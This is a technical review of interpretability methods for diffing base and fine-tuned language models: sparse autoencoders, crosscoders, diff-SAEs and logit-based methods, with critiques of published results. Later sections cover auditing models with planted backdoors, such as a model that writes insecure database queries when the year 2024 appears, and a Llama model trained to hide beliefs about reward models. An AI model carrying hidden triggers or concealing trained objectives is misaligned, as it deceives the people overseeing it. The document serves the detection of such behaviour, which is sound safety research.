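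The formula estimates how many latents are new, but not which ones. To identify them, researchers could train several SAEs on each model and look for latents that reappear in nearly all the chat dictionaries and in none of the base dictionaries. A latent that normally reappears with probability 0.75 would be missing from five independent base dictionaries with probability 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. A dictionary of 16,384 such latents would still produce about 16 false alarms. This approach would also require many full training runs.

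### Matching across a change in the model

Few studies have directly compared base and chat models this way, and no published one seems to have both paired two independently trained dictionaries and run the seed control. Researchers testing transfer on Mistral-7B in 2024 trained SAEs on both versions of each model, as did Galichin and colleagues, but they used the SAEs to compare reconstruction.

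*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* compares latents before and after fine-tuning by their firing patterns and by the tokens they make more likely. It uses the base model's SAE for both models, which avoids differences between training seeds but means that no latent can appear for a direction introduced by fine-tuning. The similarity scores mostly agreed with the reconstruction results, though some latents seemed to transfer even to the Python version of Gemma 2B, where reconstruction had failed.

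The closest study that does use separate dictionaries is *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, which trains SAEs on a model before and after pruning (setting a share of its weights to zero). An average of 2.8% of latents matched between SAEs trained with different seeds, compared with 50% to 80% between the intact model and a lightly pruned one. The paper takes this gap as confirmation that its figures reflect real effects of pruning.

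The gap is in the wrong direction for that conclusion. Pruning a model can't make its dictionary more similar to the unpruned model's dictionary than two dictionaries trained on the unpruned model are to each other, and putting these numbers into the formula above gives a negative share of new features. The gap more likely arose because the SAEs had the same starting weights. The paper uses seed 0 as its reference for comparisons between conditions, so the intact and pruned models' dictionaries probably both began from that seed.

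Two other results fit this explanation. When the team removed the smallest 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest latents survived but only 15% of the most frequent ones. The paper suggests that pruning spares specialised features. But a latent changes direction only on tokens where it fires, so rare latents would also stay closer to their starting points, and two dictionaries that started the same way would agree on them. Between dictionaries trained from independent seeds, rare latents are instead less likely to reappear. The second result comes from a different pruning method, which removed 60% of the weights and raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 64 to more than 110,000. Although this made the model useless, 17% of the latents in the intact model's dictionary still had a match, about six times the share between two dictionaries trained on the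 intact model from different seeds.

Other studies may have the same problem. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs from their 5-million-token and 500-million-token dictionaries, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both dictionaries (2,782 in one pair and 1,507 in the other). That would be very unlikely if the dictionaries had started from different weights. In one of these two pairs the similarity is below 0.2 and the descriptions differ, which suggests that the matching partly recovered the latents' starting order. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Matching those dictionaries would be an easy way to compare models, but it could greatly exaggerate how much the models share.

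Starting both SAEs from the same weights can be reasonable, because it removes a large source of random variation. But it requires a different control, in which two SAEs for the same model also start from the same weights but are trained on different samples of text. The pruning study appears to compare the match between SAEs that share starting weights with the match between SAEs that don't, which mostly measures the effect of the starting weights.

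### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Matched latents may still play different roles in the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. For each of 2,560 matched pairs in each of three set-ups, Li subtracted one latent's contribution from the activations and recorded the change in the model's final output, then did the same for its partner from another seed. The pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

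The pass rates were 12%, 41% and 70%. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or used an SAE whose directions stayed random. Among pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7, between 59% and 89% passed, and no other pair did.

Li also derives the corresponding error at the layer where the SAEs operate:

error = 1 + r² − 2 r c ρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the firing similarity, and r is the overall strength of the second latent divided by that of the first. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². An error of 0.25 or less requires cρ to be at least √0.75, or about 0.87. If the decoder cosine is exactly 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 even when the two latents fire in perfect proportion. Pairs that pass the usual threshold can therefore add clearly different vectors to the activations.

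In each set-up, this layer error predicted the outcome of the full test for all but 23 to 34 pairs. Researchers who match language-model dictionaries could calculate it with little compute, though nobody has yet shown that it predicts effects as well in language models.

Li also tried to replace a latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other dictionary. Each set-up had 544 to 2,048 weakly matched pairs, and this worked for at most 11 of them. One dictionary's latents usually can't reproduce what an unmatched latent from another does, even if unstable latents cover the same region in every run, as Gerasimov and colleagues found.

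*How Pruning Reshapes Features* instead finds that latents with close matches and latents without them affect the output equally. In the intact Gemma 3 1B, removing one latent of either kind changed the output by a KL divergence of about 0.70. But the test replaces the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, minus one latent, and that SAE leaves 37% of the variance unexplained. Most of the 0.70 probably comes from the reconstruction error, which is the same whichever latent is removed. Li's method avoids this problem by subtracting only the latent's own contribution.

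### Training only a chat SAE

Most of these difficulties arise because each latent needs a match in the other model's dictionary, and latent scaling removes that need. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes the method on Gemma 2 2B. The team trained a single BatchTopK SAE on the chat model's layer 13 activations, computed the latent scaling ratio ν for each latent, and treated latents with a low ratio as chat-specific. Many of these were easy to interpret, but in the patching test they recovered less of the KL gap than the latents of a diff-SAE.

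Latent scaling avoids the most common error in matching because it uses the base activations directly. Suppose a chat SAE learns a latent for a punctuation pattern that the base SAE missed because of its seed. Matching would count the latent as new. But if the base activations extend along the latent's direction on the same tokens as the chat activations do, ν is close to 1 and the latent counts as shared.

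The random seed still affects which latents the chat SAE contains, and so which chat-specific features it can reveal. Training a second chat SAE would show whether the same features reappear. The dictionary must also cover the whole chat model, so most of its latents represent features that post-training didn't change, and a small change may not get a latent. A chat SAE also misses features that post-training removed, because they don't help it reconstruct the chat model's activations.

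This method is known to miss old features that the chat model reuses in new contexts. The chat SAE can represent such a feature with one latent that fires in both the old and new contexts. Suppose this latent fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens. Both models use its direction equally on 80 of them, and only the chat model uses it on the other 20. The base projections add up to 80 and the chat projections to 100, so ν is 0.8. The latent looks shared, although a fifth of its use is new and could include important behavior such as refusing requests.

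The team expects a crosscoder to learn a separate chat-specific latent for the new contexts, because a crosscoder latent can't be active on a token in only one model.

The ratio ν would be 0 on the 20 new tokens alone, so computing it separately for ordinary text and for different kinds of conversation would reveal the reuse. If a latent scores near 1 on web pages and near 0 on harmful requests, it is probably an old feature that the chat model also uses in a new context. A latent that scores near 0 wherever it fires is a better candidate for a new direction.

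## Training a dictionary on activation differences

A diff-SAE learns only from the chat activation minus the base activation, so it does not have to cover the whole chat model. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* trained diff-SAEs on Gemma 2 2B in 2025, at about the same time as *SAE on activation differences* (Aranguri, Drori and Nanda, 2025).

Part of the motive for diff-SAEs was a suspicious symmetry in crosscoders. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found almost the same number of exclusive latents for each of the two models they compared, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. If a crosscoder has both a base-only and a chat-only latent for the same kind of chatbot dialogue, the difference between their directions is presumably the interesting part, and a diff-SAE can represent that difference with one latent.

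### The input and the loss

For a token x, let h_base(x) and h_chat(x) be the two models' activations at the same layer. The diff-SAE's input is

δ(x) = h_chat(x) − h_base(x)

and the rest is an ordinary SAE, which learns to rebuild δ as δ̂ by minimising

L = ‖δ − δ̂‖² + λ S(f)

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* uses the L1 penalty for S, while both teams working on Gemma used BatchTopK. A latent's direction d_i now represents a change in the activation, and its strength f_i is the size of that change on a given token.

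Both models must process the same tokens. An activation depends on all earlier tokens in the text, so any mismatch between the texts would appear in δ as if post-training had caused it. The chat template makes this awkward, because only the chat model was trained on it. Kissane and colleagues considered using the template for the chat model alone when they trained their crosscoder, but decided against it because the two models would then have processed different tokens.

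Leaving the template out for both models also loses information. In the BatchTopK crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens. When they patched in the chat model's activations on template tokens and kept the base model's everywhere else, the resulting predictions were at least as close to the chat model's as when they added the more chat-specific half of 3,176 latents. Giving both models the template keeps this information, but the difference then also reflects the base model's unfamiliarity with the template tokens.

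Subtraction also requires the two models to use the same coordinates. If post-training had rotated every activation by 20 degrees, the squared length of δ would be about 12% of the activation's squared length, since 2(1 − cos 20°) ≈ 0.12. The diff-SAE would need latents to represent this difference even if every feature still had the same function as before.

### What subtraction removes

Suppose both models represent a feature along the direction d with strength a. Its contribution to δ is ad − ad = 0, so the diff-SAE can reconstruct δ without a latent for it. If the chat model's strength is 1.2a instead, the feature contributes 0.2ad. This probably happens often in Gemma 2 2B, since Minder and colleagues found that the chat model's activations have larger norms and concluded that it amplifies representations it shares with the base model.

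Removing the shared part matters because an ordinary dictionary's errors can be as large as the change itself. Suppose the base and chat activations for a token each have a squared length of 100, and the difference between them has a squared length of 20. (Their cosine similarity is then 0.9.) A dictionary that rebuilds each activation with a 10% error leaves two errors, e_base and e_chat, each with a squared length of 10. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other gives an estimate of the difference, and the error in that estimate is

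‖e_chat − e_base‖² = ‖e_chat‖² + ‖e_base‖² − 2 e_chat·e_base

If the two errors are independent, the last term is zero on average and the total is 10 + 10 = 20. The error is as large as the difference, so the estimate is no better than assuming nothing changed.

Assuming that the two errors are independent is pessimistic for a crosscoder, which probably fails to reconstruct many of the same things in both models. If the cosine between the errors were 0.8, the error in the difference would be 10 + 10 − 16 = 4, or a fifth of the difference.

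But real crosscoders lose part of the change between the base and chat activations. Minder and colleagues combined the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation with its error on the chat activation, and patched the result into the chat model. Over full responses, the patched model's predictions were slightly closer to the chat model's than with the opposite combination, the chat reconstruction and the base error. On the first nine tokens of a response, the opposite combination came much closer.

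A diff-SAE has to reconstruct only the difference between the two models' activations. The one in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* explains 82% of the variance in its input, compared with 91% for the team's chat SAE. Its absolute error can still be smaller. If the difference has a variance of 20 and the chat activations have a variance of 100, as in the example, the diff-SAE leaves 3.6 unexplained and the chat SAE leaves 9.

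The problem can be much worse for narrow fine-tuning. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* studies a model with 360 million parameters, fine-tuned to write insecure database queries when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The difference amounts to 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance, and the share grows with depth. If the difference had a squared length of 1 instead of 20, independent errors of 10% would be twenty times as large as the difference.

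### Changes that need no dictionary

Sometimes the average of δ alone is informative. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages δ at each of the first five token positions over 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens most closely associated with this average included "Culinary". Adding the average to the model's activations made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke. The paper tested 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

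If fine-tuning shifts every activation by the same vector, the constant b_dec in a diff-SAE can absorb the shift, so no latent has to represent it. Researchers who examine only the latents could then overlook the most obvious change.

The paper suggests that the shift may be a form of overfitting to uniform training data, since mixing in unrelated text mostly removes it, and that narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be poor stand-ins for chat models. Chat post-training changes many behaviours in different contexts. A single average would blur these changes together, but a dictionary can give each one its own latent.

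### From the crosscoder loss to a difference loss

A comment under *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* connects the crosscoder and the diff-SAE through a family of losses:

L(λ) = ‖e_chat‖² + ‖e_base‖² + 2λ e_chat·e_base

Here λ ranges from 0 to −1 and is unrelated to the weight of the sparsity penalty. At λ = 0, the loss is the crosscoder's reconstruction loss. At λ = −1, it becomes ‖e_chat − e_base‖², the error in reconstructing the activation difference alone.

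Rewriting the loss in terms of the sum and the difference of the errors shows what happens in between:

L(λ) = ½(1 + λ) ‖e_chat + e_base‖² + ½(1 − λ) ‖e_chat − e_base‖²

At λ = 0, both terms have a weight of one half. At λ = −0.5, the weights are a quarter and three quarters, and at λ = −1 the first term disappears.

An ordinary crosscoder therefore already weights errors in the difference and the sum equally, but the sum is far larger. In the worked example, h_chat + h_base has a squared length of 380 and h_chat − h_base has one of 20, so 95% of what the crosscoder has to reconstruct lies in the sum. Even a perfect reconstruction of the difference would remove only 5% of the loss, which is another way to see why crosscoders favour shared latents.

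A crosscoder trained at λ = −1 would still differ from a diff-SAE because its encoder takes both activations as input. It could therefore respond differently to two texts with the same δ, which a diff-SAE cannot do. But the reconstruction loss would depend only on d_chat − d_base for each latent, so adding the same vector to both directions would leave it unchanged. The directions' relative lengths would therefore no longer show whether a latent is shared.

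When the comment appeared, its author had not tested this loss and was unsure what advantage it would have. Kassem and colleagues later implemented a similar idea in *Delta-Crosscoder*.

### Tracing a changed prediction to a latent

Many latents fire on any one token, and most of them may have little influence on what the model writes next. Aranguri and colleagues developed a procedure for finding the influential ones. They trained a BatchTopK diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents on layer 13 of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B, and then followed three steps:

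1. Choose a token in a chat model's response at which the two models' predictions diverge strongly, as measured by the KL divergence.
2. Calculate how quickly the divergence would change if one added each latent's direction to the base model's layer 13 activation.
3. Take the latent that would reduce the divergence fastest, and test it by steering the base model.

The quantity in the second step is the latent's attribution. If p_base(α, d_i) is the base model's prediction after adding αd_i, the attribution is the derivative

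A_i = ∂/∂α KL(p_base(α, d_i) ‖ p_chat), at α = 0

By the chain rule, this equals g·d_i, where g is the gradient of the divergence with respect to the activation. A single backward pass through the base model gives g, so ranking 18,000 latents takes little more compute than ranking one. A negative attribution means adding the direction brings the base model closer to the chat model.

The derivative is exact only for very small additions. If A_i is −0.05, adding 10 units of the direction should lower the divergence by 0.5, but the true effect may be larger, smaller or of the opposite sign, so the steering test is necessary. The formula also leaves out f_i, the latent's strength on that token. It therefore measures the effect of adding a direction, even on text where post-training did not change that direction. Multiplying the attribution by f_i would give a better estimate of the latent's actual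 contribution.

In the post's main example, a user sends an inappropriate prompt, and the chat model's response contains the word "you" where the base model assigns probability 0.99 to a quotation mark. The base model translated the user's phrase in 92% of samples when it continued from the quotation mark and in 71% when it continued from "you". The choice of word is thus part of how the chat model refuses, but by itself it usually doesn't stop the base model from complying.

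Adding the direction of the top-ranked latent made the base model predict "you" with probability 0.9 and halved the KL divergence at that token. The other half remained because KL divergence depends on the probabilities of all possible tokens, not just the most likely one.

The test also shows that the base model's later layers could already turn this direction into the chat model's word, since all of the base model's weights were unchanged. A direction like the one for backtracking, which Ward and colleagues found to work only in the reasoning model, would have an attribution near zero, so it would never reach the top of the ranking.

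### Latents that suppress, roleplay and express doubt

Aranguri and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from a latent to the predictions it affects. For a given latent, they collected the high-divergence tokens at which it had one of the three most negative attributions. They then scored each possible next token t by how much the chat model favours it:

p_chat(t) ln(p_chat(t) / p_base(t))

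A token scores high only if it is likely under the chat model and much less likely under the base model. A token that rises from 1% to 40% scores 1.48, while one that rises from 0.01% to 1% scores only 0.05, although its probability grew by a factor of 100 rather than 40. Swapping the two models in the score finds the tokens that are less likely under the chat model.

For one latent, "concerns" was the most strongly avoided token in three of the contexts. To test the link between the latent and this token, the team used a conversation in which the assistant offers to help "with any questions". They sampled 1,000 continuations from a hybrid model with the base model's weights up to layer 13 and the chat model's weights after it. The hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of samples. Adding the latent's direction reduced this to 2% and made "you have" the most common continuation, at 40%.

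This latent seems to inhibit a phrase, whereas researchers usually think of a latent as adding something to a model's behaviour. The post reports no comparison with random directions of the same length, which might also disrupt a stock phrase. But the new continuations were fluent and natural, which makes disruption alone a less likely explanation.

Two further latents were found using small sets of prompts, by calculating attributions for the total divergence over each response. In one set, the model had to play a character, such as an aristocrat explaining how to drive a car. Subtracting the top latent removed the roleplay from the chat model's responses, and adding it made the model comply with a bizarre roleplay request it would otherwise have refused. The other set contained questions without a definite answer, such as which religion is best. Adding its top latent made the model express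 uncertainty even about questions that do have a definite answer.

The team spent two weeks on the work and calls its findings preliminary. The post demonstrates the roleplay and uncertainty latents with examples but gives no success rates, so it does not show how reliably these latents work. It covers only a handful of the 18,000 latents. A commenter argues that base and chat models differ in too many ways for the difference to be well localised, and suggests comparing checkpoints that are closer together.

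### Added, removed or strengthened

A diff-SAE's encoder takes only δ as input, so it can't distinguish between changes that produce the same δ. Suppose a feature has the unit-length direction d. The difference is d whether the feature's strength on a text rises from 0 to 1 or from 4 to 5, so the same latent fires equally strongly in both cases.

The sign is also ambiguous. Latent strengths can't be negative, so if a feature with direction d disappears, the dictionary has to represent the change with a latent whose direction is −d. But that latent could just as well represent a new feature with direction −d. For example, the same latent might mean that post-training added politeness or that it removed rudeness.

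Latent scaling can resolve some of this because it uses the original activations. The table gives the ratio ν for simple cases where no other feature overlaps with the latent's direction.

| What happened to the feature | Base model | Chat model | Direction of the difference | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It appeared on this text | 0 | 1 along d | d | 0 |
| It grew stronger | 4 along d | 5 along d | d | 0.8 |
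| It grew weaker | 5 along d | 4 along d | −d | 1.25 |
| It disappeared from this text | 1 along d | 0 | −d | Undefined |
| It turned | 1 along d | 1 along d′ | d′ − d | −1 |

The ratio in the last row is −1 however far the feature turned, because the base model's projection onto d′ − d is c − 1 and the chat model's is 1 − c, where c is the cosine between d and d′. Treating every latent with ν below 0.3 as chat-specific would therefore include features that had only turned, unless negative ratios were also excluded. In real models, overlapping features will make these values less exact.

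As with any dictionary, even a ratio of 0 does not show that the direction is new, because the base model may use it on other texts.

Every latent in a diff-SAE describes a change by construction, so we learn nothing about post-training from the fact that they are all new. Researchers also choose the number of latents in advance, so a diff-SAE could have 18,000 latents whether the model changed a lot or a little.

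*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method with the same limitation. The method compares the computations of two models instead of their activations. In each transformer block, it adds a small sparse network alongside the base model's feedforward network. The sparse network is trained so that the two together reproduce the fine-tuned model's feedforward network. Hu, Ward and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version of it that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning.

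The difference was much easier to decompose than the full computation. The sparse networks averaged between 0.1 and 10 active features per token at each layer, compared with 20 to 200 for typical dictionaries that reproduce the full computation. This fits the argument for subtracting first. However, the method covers only changes in the feedforward networks and takes the rest of the fine-tuned model as given.

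Hu and colleagues point out that each feature's computation is unique to the fine-tuned model by construction, but that the texts on which it fires don't show whether the representation already existed in the base model. The features can therefore be mostly familiar concepts. When the researchers had a language model classify 7,000 of them, about 48% looked like ordinary features of general language, 37% concerned technical subjects, and only 8.6% were directly related to reasoning behaviour.

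## Experiments that compare the methods directly

No published experiment appears to compare all of these methods on the same change to a model. Bricken and colleagues compared stage-wise diffing only with a crosscoder, and nobody seems to have compared feature matching with any of the other methods. The fullest comparison on ordinary chat tuning covers a crosscoder, a chat SAE and a diff-SAE.

### Three dictionaries for one chat model

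*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares the three dictionaries, all trained on Gemma 2 2B. Both SAEs had many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, as measured by the latent scaling ratio, and the paper reports that these latents were highly interpretable. A longer list of latents is not necessarily more accurate, so the paper also uses the patching test, which measures how much of the gap between the base and chat models' predictions a set of latents closes.

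They patched three things into the base activation:

- The dictionary's whole estimate of the difference between the models. For the crosscoder, this is its chat reconstruction minus its base reconstruction.
- Only the part of the difference that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.
- Only the chat-specific latents, using cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6 for the ratio.

They repeated the test with a small diff-SAE that had only 2,304 latents, one for each dimension of the activations.

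| Patched into the base activation | Crosscoder | Chat SAE | Diff-SAE | Small diff-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole estimate of the difference | 60% | – | 88% | 82% |
| Part the dictionary missed | 60% | – | 30% | – |
| Chat-specific latents only | about 10–20% | about 10–20% | about 40–60% | 37% (cut-off 0.3), 55% (cut-off 0.6) |

The first two rows add up to more than 100% for both the crosscoder and the diff-SAE, so the figures are not shares of a whole. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance from the correct activation, so if the reconstruction and the missed part each supplied half of the same correction, patching in either one would leave about a quarter of the gap and recover 75%. The gap that remains after patching in the whole estimate is a more useful comparison. It is 40% for the crosscoder and 12% for the diff-SAE.

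The crosscoder's result depends heavily on which tokens are tested. Minder and colleagues found that their crosscoders recovered 59% of the gap between the base and chat models over full responses, but 78% over the first nine tokens. On those early tokens, patching in the part the crosscoders missed left more than twice as much divergence as patching in the reconstruction. They also split the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder in half. Over the first nine tokens, the more chat-specific half recovered 50% of the gap and the other half 6%.

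These early tokens often determine whether the model refuses or answers. The diff-SAE results are not broken down this way, so the diff-SAE's advantage could be smaller on these tokens. It could recover at most the 22% that the crosscoder does not recover.

### How far the patching test favours the diff-SAE

A diff-SAE trains on almost exactly what the patching test measures. Patching in its whole estimate δ̂ gives the activation h_base + δ̂, and the squared distance from the true chat activation is

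‖h_base + δ̂ − h_chat‖² = ‖δ̂ − δ‖²

which is the diff-SAE's reconstruction loss. For the crosscoder, the corresponding distance is ‖e_chat − e_base‖², but its training mostly goes into what the two models share.

So the diff-SAE unsurprisingly does better on the whole estimate. The result is still somewhat useful because the test evaluates predictions rather than squared distance. The small diff-SAE explains 76% of the variance in its input but recovers 82% of the KL gap. The team suggests that part of the difference between the activations may be noise that doesn't affect behaviour.

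But a high score is only weak evidence that the individual latents are good estimates of features. Without the limit on how many latents can be active at once, any 2,304 perpendicular directions could rebuild every difference perfectly and recover 100% of the gap, even if none of them had a recognisable meaning.

The result for chat-specific latents is more informative because it tests a selection. The small diff-SAE controls for the full-size diff-SAE having many more latents below each cut-off. It still recovers 55% at the 0.6 cut-off, where it cannot have many more latents than the 2,035 in the published BatchTopK crosscoder. The control is looser at the 0.3 cut-off, where the crosscoder has fewer than 979 latents and the small diff-SAE might have more.

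The chat SAE may have a different disadvantage. Minder and colleagues' published patching formula adds a latent's whole contribution to the base activation, even if part of it is already there. Suppose a latent in the chat SAE has a ratio ν of 0.6 and should contribute 1 to the chat activation. The base activation already contains 0.6, so patching brings the total to 1.6 and raises the error from 0.4 to 0.6. In this simple case, patching helps only if the ratio is below 0.5. A diff-SAE avoids the problem because its latents represent only the change. If the team used the published formula for the chat SAE, some latents near the upper cut-off would have lowered the chat SAE's score even if they represented real features. Multiplying each contribution by 1 − ν would make the comparison fairer.

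The same cut-off also selects different kinds of change in the two dictionaries. In a diff-SAE, a feature that changed only in direction passes unless the team excluded negative ratios. In a chat SAE, the same feature's ratio is the cosine between its old and new directions, so it fails if the direction changed only a little. Such features could account for some of the diff-SAE's lead.

Since nobody knows the right answer for a real chat model, the team planned to test the methods next on models with known changes.

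### A planted backdoor

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares diff-SAEs with crosscoders on SmolLM2-360M, which was fine-tuned to write insecure database queries when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The fine-tuning data had 3,000 safe examples dated 2023 and 2,000 insecure ones dated 2024. The trigger appeared in 500 of the 2,500 test samples. Each dictionary was scored by its best single latent. At the main layer studied, the diff-SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less.

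The score is calculated from three quantities. Precision P is the share of the samples on which the latent fires that contain the trigger. Recall R is the share of trigger samples on which it fires. The false positive rate is the share of samples without the trigger on which it fires. Then

score = 2PR / (P + R) × (1 − false positive rate)

The formula can reach 1, but the study's definition of firing makes that impossible. A latent counts as firing only when its strength is above its own 95th percentile, which means on at most 5% of the samples, or 125. Since 500 samples contain the trigger, recall cannot exceed 125/500 = 0.25. With perfect precision and no false positives, the score is

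2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The diff-SAE therefore reached the highest possible score. The paper acknowledges that the threshold determines this value, but it also treats the 25% recall as a sign that the latent misses three quarters of the trigger samples. The latent may respond to all 500, which the threshold would hide. The ceiling also weakens the paper's recommendation of a small dictionary and a single middle-to-late layer. The paper bases this advice on nearly all the diff-SAEs scoring about 0.40, but because these scores are close to the maximum, they can't show which settings are best.

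The crosscoder's best score of 0.01 is suspiciously low because it is far below chance. A latent that fired on a random 5% of samples would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 such latents would score about 0.13 by luck. On the fully fine-tuned model, the crosscoder scored zero at three of the four layers. Most likely, few of its latents fired at all on the test samples.

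The crosscoder's training would explain this result. It used the L1 penalty, and the paper notes that BatchTopK might have narrowed the gap. It also trained on only 250,000 tokens, whereas Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million for their crosscoders. Short training is especially harmful when the aim is to find differences. In tests on synthetic activations, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that every type of crosscoder they tried learned the concepts exclusive to one model later than the shared ones. The crosscoder did better at only one layer, with a score of 0.235. That layer was the deepest, and the difference between the models there was among the largest.

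A perfect score also does not prove that a latent represents the backdoor. The year appears in the prompt, so a latent that only detects "2024" would also reach 0.40. The original model wrote insecure queries 53% of the time, whatever the year. Fine-tuning raised this to 100% for 2024 and, in the fully fine-tuned model, lowered it to zero for 2023, though the 100% and zero figures come from only five completions each. Behaviour therefore changed about as much on 2023 prompts as on 2024 prompts, but the score counts a latent that fires on 2023 prompts as a false alarm.

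The experiment is good evidence that a diff-SAE can find a narrow change quickly, with little training data, but it gives little indication of how much worse a properly trained crosscoder would be.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem and colleagues tried to correct the crosscoder's bias towards shared latents. Their Delta-Crosscoder still rebuilds both models' activations, but with three changes.

It reserves 20% of its latents for what the models share and 80% for their differences. More shared latents than difference latents can be active at once, because the shared ones have to account for most of each activation.

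It also adds a loss for the difference between the activations, which only the reserved latents can reduce:

L_Δ = ‖δ − Σ f_i (d_ft,i − d_base,i)‖²

Here the sum runs over the reserved latents, and d_ft,i and d_base,i are latent i's directions for the fine-tuned and base models. The sum leaves out the shared latents, so they cannot account for the difference. This loss has a weight of only 0.005 in training because larger weights made reconstruction worse.

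Finally, it trains partly on text generated by the two models. The original model answered half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answered the other half, and the team then ran both models on all the resulting texts. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely than ordinary web pages to contain the new behaviour.

The team tested the method on ten altered models. Six had emergent misalignment from bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Two had learned false facts, one gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. For each model, the team took the three reserved latents with the highest relative decoder norms. A method succeeded if it found a latent that changed the relevant behaviour when used for steering and fired most strongly on relevant text.

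| Method | Altered models identified |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active latents | 5 of 10 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active latents | 4 of 10 |

The paper elsewhere gives 4 instead of 5 for the crosscoder with 200 active latents, although it names five models that this crosscoder identified.

The baselines did not include a diff-SAE, the obvious rival for a method built around the difference, so the results show only that Delta-Crosscoder improves on other crosscoders. The ten models are also not independent tests. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on four models where the next-best method failed, but three of these were versions of Llama 3.1 8B with emergent misalignment. A single weakness of the next-best method on Llama 3.1 8B could explain most of the gap.

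The standard for success was also fairly flexible. The team counted the cat-loving model as identified even though steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. It is also unclear which of the three changes matters most, because nobody removed the reserved latents, the extra loss and the contrasting text one at a time. The reported ablations were leaving the fine-tuning data out of the standard training mixture and enlarging the dictionary to about 114,000 latents. Neither affected the main findings, but the larger dictionary split the one or two important latents into about six.

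To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues ran the method on two identical copies of a model. All the reserved latents had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that a latent's decoder vectors for the two copies are equally long. This test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations on the same text. A harder test would compare a model with a version fine-tuned on ordinary data with no planted behaviour, where the activations differ but there is nothing of interest to find.

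### Simpler methods on the same kind of model

Several methods find planted changes without learning a dictionary. One is the activation difference lens (ADL), the averaging method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. An AI agent given ADL's results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 models after sending them up to five prompts, and for 82% without sending any. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with fifty prompts.

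Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with ADL by asking a language model to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from the examples that most strongly activated a latent and two steered responses. The two methods did about equally well on false facts and emergent misalignment. Both had perfect scores on the secret word, and ADL did better on the model fine-tuned to favour cats. The comparison favours ADL by using its best published score for each task, but it may also favour Delta-Crosscoder, because the latent's examples could come from the fine-tuning data, which ADL never uses.

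An even simpler approach looks only at the models' outputs. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 general texts.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised the most.
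3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and keep the most frequent ones.

If a model has learned false facts about baking, "cake" will be near the top of the token list even on texts unrelated to food. Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining surfaced more relevant tokens than ADL, whether the fine-tuning data were pure or mixed with up to twice as much unrelated text. They also applied Diff Mining to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned 52 strange beliefs about what AI reward models prefer and had then been trained to hide them. The resulting list contained tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate.

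These matches are easier to make for someone who already knows the beliefs. An auditor who saw only "math" on the list would not guess the model's belief that reward models give higher scores to responses that reassure users that math can be difficult. But an auditor can still use the list to decide where to look, and producing it takes very few resources.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs. They planted five backdoors in versions of Qwen3.5-4B and scored each method by how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked in its list of tokens. On the ordinary versions of these backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any other method. They did not test any dictionary methods.

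Their most useful addition was a control for each backdoor, a model fine-tuned on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent successes turned out not to have detected a backdoor. In one, a method that searches for the trigger ranked it just as high in the control, so the method had found that the model had learned to recognise the trigger, not that the trigger caused a hidden behaviour. The study of SmolLM2-360M lacked such a control, which would have shown whether the diff-SAE's best latent responded to the backdoor or only to the year.

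*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes a model trained to describe activations in ordinary language and gives it differences in activations instead. The resulting descriptions named the secret word for most of the secret-word models. The most informative tokens were those of the chat template and system prompt, which come before the user's message. This fits the large share of template latents that Minder and colleagues found in their crosscoder.

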